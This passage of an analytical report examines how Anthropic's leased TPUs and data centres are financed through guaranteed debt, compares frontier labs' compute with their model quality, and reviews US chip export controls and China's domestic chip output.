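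Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice after an initial period. They can give notice on the first agreement from January 2027 and on the second from March, so Anthropic could lose some of the capacity in early April and the rest by the end of May. Musk said SpaceX asked for the short term, according to TensorFeed. The short term lets SpaceX take the chips back for Grok or ask for a higher price.

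The clause could also help Anthropic, which says it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up the SpaceX rental first. But if SpaceX left in April, Anthropic would have trouble replacing the capacity, because much of the long-term capacity won't be ready by then. The Louisiana site will only be starting up in the second quarter of 2027, and Nscale's 460 megawatts are due late that year. By leaving, SpaceX would lose its largest known AI customer, so it probably won't leave unless another use for the chips is worth at least as much.

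### How lenders paid for a gigawatt of TPUs

Anthropic gets its leased TPUs through a financing that Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes in detail. Investors led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages committed $34.5 billion, enough to buy more than 1 GW of TPU systems. The arrangement works as follows:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the systems for five years.
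2. A company that exists only for this deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows from the investors against Anthropic's promised payments.
3. AI XPV Platform buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic. It borrows in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never runs far ahead of the equipment. It should have drawn around $24 billion by summer 2027.
4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
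5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers most of what the protected lenders are still owed.

Lenders call a company like this a special purpose vehicle. It holds the racks, the lease and the debt together, so lenders know which payments and equipment back their loans. Because Anthropic leases the racks, it doesn't need $34.5 billion in cash upfront. If its lease payments repaid the whole debt over five years at an average interest rate of 6%, they would come to about $8 billion a year.

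The debt has three parts, or tranches, with different protections:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0bn | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24.0bn | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Suppose Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $20 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would receive the $20 billion, Broadcom would pay them the other $10 billion, and the B lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would get their $30 billion from the sale and the B lenders would get $2 billion. Broadcom's reported maximum payment is $29 billion, so the A1 and A2 lenders could lose about $1 billion if the racks were worthless.

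The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch treats this as the most that Broadcom's guarantee could be worth to A2 lenders, because A2 is also repaid first and so would have had a lower rate than B even without the guarantee.

The guarantee probably matters more for the amount of money it attracted. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* reports that Blackstone, which also helped finance the deal, expects credit agencies to rate Anthropic BB+, just below investment grade. Many insurers and pension funds limit how much they lend to companies rated below investment grade. Broadcom's guarantee lets them rely largely on Broadcom's credit instead.

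A larger financing followed on 26 October 2026, when Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to fund a new company that will spend $63 billion on Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that if Anthropic defaults, Broadcom will make up the difference between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding debt. For example, if $60 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion.

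Lenders therefore accepted more risk than in the first deal. Broadcom would pay at most about $43 billion, or 68% of the financing, compared with 84% in the earlier deal. Andrew Giudici of the credit rating agency KBRA warned that lenders would find it harder to replace a tenant because TPUs suit fewer customers than Nvidia's chips.

Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can also cover some of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that Broadcom can turn into Anthropic shares. The interest rate is usually 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic doesn't meet certain revenue conditions. Broadcom profits from selling the chips, but if Anthropic fails, it could lose money on both the guarantee and the notes.

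### Google's guarantees for the buildings

Anthropic also needs somewhere to run the TPUs. Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres for the cloud company Fluidstack, which will rent the space to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

| Project | IT power | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | 378 MW | $3.20bn | $8.5m |
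| Barber Lake | 207 MW | $1.73bn | $8.4m |
| Abernathy | 168 MW | $1.30bn | $7.7m |
| River Bend | 245 MW | $3.25bn | $13.3m |
| Meridian Arc | 430 MW | $5.70bn | $13.3m |
| Total | 1,428 MW | $15.18bn | $10.6m |

The differences in debt per megawatt may reflect how much of their own money the developers put in as well as what the buildings cost. Debt for the buildings averaged less than a third of the debt for the TPUs that will go inside them, per megawatt. Together, the two debts come to about $45 billion per gigawatt.

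At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf owns the site and has promised to finish the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent as each one opens, under a ten-year lease that it can extend twice, by five years each time. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

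The Lake Mariner loan carries an interest rate of 7.75%, well above the rate on the A2 debt, although Google is at least as creditworthy as Broadcom. One likely reason is that Google's guarantee takes effect only when a building's lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the work.

Google has since guaranteed a bigger commitment, the $19 billion of lease payments for data centre space that Anthropic will lease from TeraWulf in Kentucky, according to Mint. If Anthropic becomes insolvent, Google will pay either the remaining rent or a termination fee.

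### Is money the limit?

Epoch AI concludes from these deals that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. They arranged much of the lending before that revenue grew sharply, and provided $4.5 billion without any guarantee from Broadcom. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone say the TPU deal is the first on a platform that should finance more than 20 GW for AI labs by the end of 2028.

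Epoch published its analysis in August 2026, before the stock market fell. The Nasdaq fell 5.3% in October, its worst month since March 2025, and chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Clubic reported in *Anthropic : la croissance des revenus ralentit* (2026) that OpenAI was struggling to raise $30 billion before its planned stock market listing.

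Smaller suppliers have had the most trouble. The technology analyst Nick Patience reported on 19 November that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds were yielding around 15%, that Nscale still hadn't found financing for its Anthropic contract, and that Lambda had missed a deadline for securing its site. Musk had written in October that debt markets were almost closed to companies that depended on AI data centres for revenue. He may have exaggerated, since SpaceX competes with the neoclouds whose collapse he was predicting, but the CoreWeave yield shows that lenders had become much more cautious.

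In its amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that some suppliers rely on outside finance or guarantees, and that if these become unavailable, the capacity it has contracted for could arrive late, cost more or never arrive. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic added this one only in November, and Nscale and Lambda are already examples of it.

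High interest rates alone probably wouldn't stop much construction. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years costs about $8.2 billion a year at 6% interest and $10.3 billion at 15%, so a lab would pay about a quarter more for its chips. Anthropic already pays a large premium for short-term compute, so it could accept this increase if it needed the capacity. The greater danger is that lenders won't lend to a neocloud at any rate it can afford, which appears to be happening to Nscale.

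Stronger companies could still raise large sums that autumn. The banks announced the $63 billion Broadcom financing during the October sell-off. SpaceX arranged a $40 billion deal with Apollo to lease chips and servers, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026). On 18 November Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and raised about $81.3 billion, enough to cover more than a year of its commitments.

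Epoch's conclusion still seems right for Anthropic in 2026 and most of 2027, because the Nscale contract and the doubtful part of the Lambda contract together make up less than a tenth of Anthropic's commitments. A lab that depended mainly on neoclouds would be in a much weaker position.

It is less clear whether the same method could pay for 20 GW. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone would cost about $690 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed 68% of that, the same share as in its second deal, it would be liable for up to $470 billion, more than six times its guarantees so far. Lenders might eventually accept smaller guarantees if Anthropic keeps paying on time. Otherwise, financing will be limited by how much risk Broadcom, Google and Nvidia can take on before lenders doubt their ability to pay too.

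As with Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI, claims on these guarantees would probably come in a slump, when the guarantors' own sales were falling too. Columbia Business School professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh told Fortune that supplier guarantees may make each loan safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

The Bank of England gave a similar warning in late November, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread. It also expected the largest cloud companies to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank was assessing risks to the financial system and didn't claim that labs had run out of money. But if those risks became real, lenders could withdraw from good and bad projects alike, and even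 a lab with plenty of cash would have some suppliers that couldn't finish their data centres.

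## Do the developers with the most compute build the best models?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably had more compute than any other frontier lab, and Anthropic had about two thirds as much. Less than a year later, their best models were roughly equally capable. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for five labs. Meta's row covers only its AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

| Lab | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% range for 2025 |
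|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for the top two, OpenAI and DeepMind, overlap so much that their order could easily be reversed. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, there is about a 40% chance that DeepMind had more compute.

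xAI's range is narrow because SpaceX has said which chips its Colossus sites contain, although a newer run of Epoch AI's model gives a slightly higher figure of 635,000. Meta's range is wide because Meta doesn't publish how it divides its chips. Epoch assumes that about three quarters of Meta's 2.3 million H100e were running and that about half of those went to the AI lab. The rest chose posts and advertisements. The lab's share could plausibly have been anywhere from a third to four fifths.

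The gaps have probably changed in 2026, though nobody has published a full set of estimates for the year. By the middle of the year, the Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100e, but xAI had rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which left xAI with roughly 1.1 million. SpaceX also agreed to rent about 280,000 H100e to Google from October. Anthropic gained about 280,000 H100e from Colossus 1 and another 200,000 at Project Rainier in the first half of the year. Those two additions alone would bring it to nearly 1.7 million, about what OpenAI had at the start of the year.

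OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending to $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic spends at least as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its 2026 total will be about $29 billion or more. Spending $29 billion would put it at 58% of OpenAI's planned total, up from 42% in 2025.

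### Model quality in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. For scale, OpenAI's best score rose 11 points from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 and found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra about level with it.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, publishes another index. The company revises the tests often, so scores from different months aren't comparable. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 65 in June, 60 in August and 50 in September. The table gives the score of the best model tested from each lab. The August figures come from the company's *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), the September figures from its announcement of a new version, and Anthropic's November score from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber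 Model*.

| Lab | August 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 61 | 53 | 65 |
| OpenAI | 59 | 53 | Second |
| Google | Below 54 | – | Third |
| Meta | 54 | 48 | 44 |
| xAI | 54 | – | – |

Meta was five points behind the leaders in September and 21 points behind in November. Part of that change comes from the index itself, since Muse Spark 1.3, the Meta model that scored 48 in September, now scores 37, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*. Meta's November score is for its newer model, Muse Wonder, not the stronger version, Muse Wonder Full.

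The ranking of models also depends on the task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on a test of business workflows, compared with 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, Muse Wonder passed 6% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%.

### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

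Anthropic's disadvantage in R&D compute was probably smaller than its disadvantage in total compute, which makes it a weaker counterexample to the idea that more compute produces a better model. Anthropic spent about 60% of its 2025 compute budget on R&D, while OpenAI spent about half. Applying those shares to their fleets gives Anthropic about 720,000 H100e for R&D and OpenAI about 870,000, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap in R&D compute spending was larger, at $4.1 billion for Anthropic and roughly $8 billion for OpenAI.

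Anthropic's lead may itself be due to scale. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* explains that among models anyone can download, larger ones tend to be more accurate on a particular test of knowledge. Fable 5's record score on that test hints that it was larger than any model Anthropic had released before, but Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes, so this is unconfirmed.

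Meta has had more compute than it managed to use well. By late 2024 it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, and Meta never released the model. It then hired a largely new team. That team's first model, Muse Spark, scored 155 on the ECI in April 2026, one point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

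xAI is known for its huge data centres, but it had the least compute of the five labs at the end of 2025. Its fleet therefore doesn't show that plentiful compute can produce a weaker model. A better example is its model Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained it with 5 × 10^26 operations, nearly eight times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later. Grok 4 scored 147 on the ECI and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch labels both compute figures speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap, but an eightfold advantage should have been easy to see if compute were all that mattered.

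### Why five labs can't settle the question

The rank correlation between two orderings is 1 if they match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Between compute at the end of 2025 and the November 2026 ranking, it is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on whether Meta or xAI comes last. This is weak evidence that more compute goes with better models, because if the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this high would still occur by chance 12 to 18% of the time.

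The correlation also depends on which month's ranking is used. It falls to about 0.15 with the August ranking, in which Google was behind Meta and xAI. Google's position changed within two months because it released Gemini 4, while the compute figures in the calculation stayed the same.

Compute at the end of 2025 may also be the wrong figure for a model released in November 2026. A fleet that grows fourfold a year is more than three times as large after ten months. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute grew as quickly as their spending, Anthropic's compute rose from 68% of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 to about 87% by the end of October 2026. But the latest figure alone would be wrong too, because a new model builds on experiments from the year before. The best measure would be each lab's R&D compute over the model's whole development, which no lab publishes.

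Good models also bring in money that pays for compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the company then signed several large compute deals. A strong correlation between compute and model quality late in 2026 could therefore partly reflect developers with successful models buying more compute.

### What 809 models show

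A larger sample makes it possible to separate compute from skill. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, with estimates of their training compute. Their regression has this form:

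log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log10(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, after a correction for guessing. The period effect measures progress that all developers share, the developer effect measures how much better one company does with the same compute, and the remainder covers everything particular to a model.

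Ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would raise a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 90% only to 95%. Two labs with very different amounts of compute can therefore look similar on an easy test. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the general point that when a measure has an upper limit, the gap between a large spender and a small one eventually shrinks, even if the large one stays far ahead in compute.

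Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the differences in performance and developer effects explained 14 to 18%. Much of the rest came from differences between individual models. Among major developers alone, compute's share rose to 45%.

Compute mattered most for the best models. Researchers broke down the improvement from the 30.2% scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B to the 84.6% scored by OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

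| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Everything else about the model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

According to the table, extra compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement. However, the estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is almost certainly too high. It is about 4 × 10^27 operations, roughly 5,000 times the figure for Llama 2 70B. If each H100 performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2024 would have needed about 300 days to perform that many. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and for most of the previous year it had much less compute than it did at the end of 2024.

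If the real figure were a tenth as large, compute would still account for about 2.1 of the 2.5 points. But the effect of compute seems to weaken as models grow. Among the larger models from major developers, ten times the compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds. With both the smaller figure and this weaker effect, compute would explain about 1.3 points, or half of the improvement. This calculation is rough because correcting the data would also change the other estimates. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the doubtful compute figures and still found that compute was the largest source of progress at the frontier.

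The study can also convert developer effects into compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ 0.79)

A developer with a factor of 10 needs only a tenth of the compute that a small developer needs to get the same score. Nvidia and Microsoft, whose effects were both about 1.41, had factors of about 61, the highest among the companies the researchers focused on. The factors were about 10 for OpenAI and 9 for Anthropic, though both estimates are very uncertain. The data up to March 2025 therefore provide no evidence that Anthropic got more out of its compute than OpenAI did.

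Models from the same company also differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. After the researchers accounted for compute, developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. At the end of 2025, the largest of the five frontier labs had less than three times the total compute of the smallest, so one unusually good or bad model can easily change how the labs rank on model quality.

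The sample is less varied than its size suggests, because most of the models are versions of about 200 base models. It also leaves out reasoning models, which have dominated the frontier since the study's data ended. When the researchers added ten of them, compute was still the main driver of progress at the frontier, but by a smaller margin. The study supports a strong link between training compute and quality up to early 2025, but it can't show how much of the lead in late 2026 comes from training compute rather than reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.

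### Can better methods make up for less compute?

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, with a 95% range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

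Newer estimates tend to be higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates four- or fivefold by comparing models with Meta's first two Llama families, but its ranges run from almost no progress to tenfold. *The Closing Window* (2026) finds published estimates as high as sixtyfold.

These rates make it possible to translate a compute disadvantage into time. A lab can make up for having less compute if its methods are far enough ahead of its rival's:

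| Rival's compute advantage | Lead needed if progress is 2.7-fold a year | Lead needed if progress is sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5 months | 3 months |
| Threefold | 13 months | 7 months |
| Tenfold | 28 months | 15 months |

OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, so Anthropic could have matched it with a lead of three to five months in methods, which seems achievable for a good research team. A lead of 15 months or more would be very hard to keep, since rivals can hire a lab's researchers and study its products.

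The table assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that the most important methods save proportionally more at larger scales. They started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed without each. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. After adding others from published research, they could still explain a gain of less than 100 times at small scale.

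The researchers then compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. They trained both at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the largest models of 2023 and could explain a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

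That is an enormous extrapolation, since their largest transformer had 29 million parameters and DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion. The advantage could level off somewhere between those sizes. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also found that the most valuable improvements tend to depend on scale. Those improvements made no difference to a small model or made it slightly worse, while improvements that don't depend on scale helped it.

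If this pattern holds at the frontier, a lab with more compute gains more from the same published idea. It is also more likely to find new ones, because a lab that can run only small experiments might reject a method that works well in a large model. The time leads in the table would then be underestimates, because a lab with less compute would also get less from its methods.

### Compute after training

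A model's benchmark score also depends on how much compute it uses to answer. *AI #172* cites a reminder from OpenAI's Noam Brown that scores increasingly rise with the compute allowed, so a score means little unless the amount of compute is also given. GPT-5.5 scored 159 on the ECI in April 2026, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more compute per answer, scored 161.

Leaderboards usually show a model's score at its most expensive setting. Running Artificial Analysis' full set of tests on Fable 5 cost nearly $10,000, twice as much as on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and the score was only 5.7% higher. A lab can provide enough compute for a tester to use a model this way even when it couldn't provide as much to every customer.

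A lab short of compute can delay releasing its best model, limit how much customers use it, charge more for it or steer them to a smaller one. Anthropic used several of these methods in 2026. It restricted usage in the spring, and in June it set Fable 5's price at twice that of Opus 4.8. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic now recommends its cheaper Opus 5.5 for most tasks and Fable 5.2 for harder ones. This advice would make sense for customers even without a shortage, and Fable 5.2 is faster and 20% cheaper than Fable 5.

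An efficient model needs less compute to serve the same demand. *AI #172* quotes figures from the computer scientist Dawn Song for a test of AI agents in which Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about equally. Fable 5 cost about $15.70 per task and GPT-5.5 about $3.80. Prices include profit, so they don't measure compute directly. But if compute use differed by a roughly similar ratio, Anthropic needed several times as much compute as OpenAI to do the same work, even though it had less compute available at the time.

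This problem affected the whole industry. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A lab with plenty of chips can earn more from a slightly weaker model by serving more people. OpenAI's larger fleet may therefore have helped its sales more than its benchmark scores.

### Three claims about compute

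The claim that compute decides the AI race may mean several things. The weakest version is that a lab needs a minimum amount of compute to compete, which is almost certainly true. The minimum needed to stay at the frontier keeps rising. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

The final training run of a capable model can require little compute relative to what the largest developers have. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese lab DeepSeek used about 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train V3.2, which scored 147 on the ECI in December 2025, matching the score OpenAI's o3 had reached in April. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per H100e, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could in principle have done that many operations in under two hours. But V3.2 was well behind the best models of December,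 and the estimate excludes the experiments that made the final run possible.

The minimum also seems to be less compute than any of the five largest labs has. In August 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' index, ahead of Meta and xAI at 54. Epoch believes all five US labs had more compute than any other developer.

A stronger claim is that more compute produces a better model, other things being equal. The regression supports this, and so do models that one company releases on the same day. OpenAI released GPT-5 in three sizes in August 2025. The full model scored 150 on the ECI, the mini version 146 and the nano version 141. The developer and the date were the same, so neither can explain the gap. OpenAI doesn't publish how it trained each version, and the smaller ones also use less compute per answer, so the comparison shows that scale helps a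 capable developer a lot but can't isolate the effect of training compute.

The evidence suggests that having the most compute doesn't guarantee a lab the best model. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. When Epoch examined later leads in 2026, the longest had lasted just over three months, even though OpenAI's compute had grown 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Two months later, Anthropic had the top overall score.

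Labs also work on their weaknesses. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compared developers' new models with the ones they replaced and found that developers improved most in the skills where they had lagged. It found no evidence that developers improved more in a skill when a rival was stronger in it. Shared benchmarks give every lab similar targets, which helps keep their overall scores close.

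The regression suggests that a modest advantage in compute raises scores only slightly. If OpenAI used 1.5 times as much training compute as Anthropic and everything else were equal, OpenAI's model would score about 73% on a test where Anthropic's scored 70%. A better training method or one disappointing model could easily reverse that lead. A tenfold advantage would be much harder to overcome, but no frontier lab is known to have had one over its closest rivals. At the end of 2025, the lab with the most compute had less than three times as much as the lab in fifth place.

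## What happens to developers cut off from the leading chips?

The leading American labs have fairly similar amounts of compute, so comparing them reveals little about a developer with far less. Chinese labs are a better test because the US government has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. Based on estimates in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), all of China had roughly 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, only slightly more than OpenAI alone used. But Chinese labs have smuggled chips, rented them abroad and trained on American models' answers, so nobody has seen what happens to a capable lab that loses all access.

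### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules requiring a licence to ship chips like Nvidia's H100 to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections to other chips, which it could sell there without a licence. A year later, BIS replaced the limit on connection speed with one on performance density, or computing power relative to the size of the chip, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The H800 then required a licence too.

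Nvidia then designed the much slower H20 for China. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s, which Epoch AI counts as about 220,000 H100e. That is around $80,000 per H100e, more than five times the price of the same peak speed in a GB200. The H20 has plenty of fast memory, so it is better at inference than its peak speed suggests, but it was an expensive way to train a model. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that BIS added in December 2024.

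The Trump administration changed its chip export policy several times. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20. In May it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in January, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In July it allowed H20 sales again, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip.

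That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the stronger H200 in exchange for a payment to the US government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. Two months later, Nvidia had sold none, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

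Chinese companies could rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that renting out computing power wasn't an export because the provider shipped nothing to the user. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts much of this renting. It requires a licence when a data centre anywhere uses advanced chips to provide a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Linked data centres count as one, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*.

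A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, those chips could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3.2 in a little over five months, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take 52 years. The rule therefore allows enough computing power for small projects but not for training a flagship model. A lab might still be able to serve customers from many small, unconnected sites.

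Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. The rule may face a legal challenge because BIS earlier asked Congress for a law giving it power over remote access.

Congress may now tighten US curbs on chip sales to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act would tighten limits on sales of chipmaking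 equipment by foreign companies such as ASML and require them to get US permission to service restricted machines already in China. Congress has yet to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

### What China can make itself

Huawei, whose chips are called Ascend, is China's leading AI chip designer. Cambricon, a smaller company in Beijing, is growing quickly from a low base. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI, which counts Cambricon's main chip as 0.26 H100e.

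| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, chips | 450,000 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Huawei, H100e | 180,000 | 530,000 | 880,000 |
| Cambricon, chips | 25,000 | 110,000 | 500,000 (company target) |
| Cambricon, H100e | 6,500 | 29,000 | – |
| Nvidia, chips | – | 4.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Nvidia, H100e | – | 5.4 million (second half only) | 23 million |

Huawei's expected output for 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and less than half of what Broadcom shipped to Google and its customers in the third quarter alone. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

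Huawei is making more chips, but the average chip is getting weaker. Its newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the H100's peak 8-bit speed, while the older 910C has nearly four fifths. Many of the 910C's logic dies reportedly came from TSMC. For the 950, Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which can't buy the most advanced lithography machines.

SMIC prints fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Huawei made the 950's two dies much smaller than the 910C's, probably to improve yields.

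Memory is an even tighter limit. Multiplying Epoch AI's chip counts for 2026 by each chip's peak speed shows how much of Huawei's output depends on foreign memory:

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably Chinese, slower than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
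| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Foreign HBM thus supports more than two fifths of the total. Chinese companies stockpiled over 10 million stacks before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, it could make around 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. That forecast excludes chips that don't use HBM, like the 950PR, so Huawei's total could be higher.

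China's memory makers are expanding quickly, but Nvidia is also improving its chips. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei in 2026, and that this advantage will fall to 11 times by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory rises from 2.7 times to nine times, so the gap in total computing power narrows only from about 200-fold to 100-fold. Huawei's output in 2028 is about 3% of Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth, compared with about 1% by computing power.

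### The $5.6 million model

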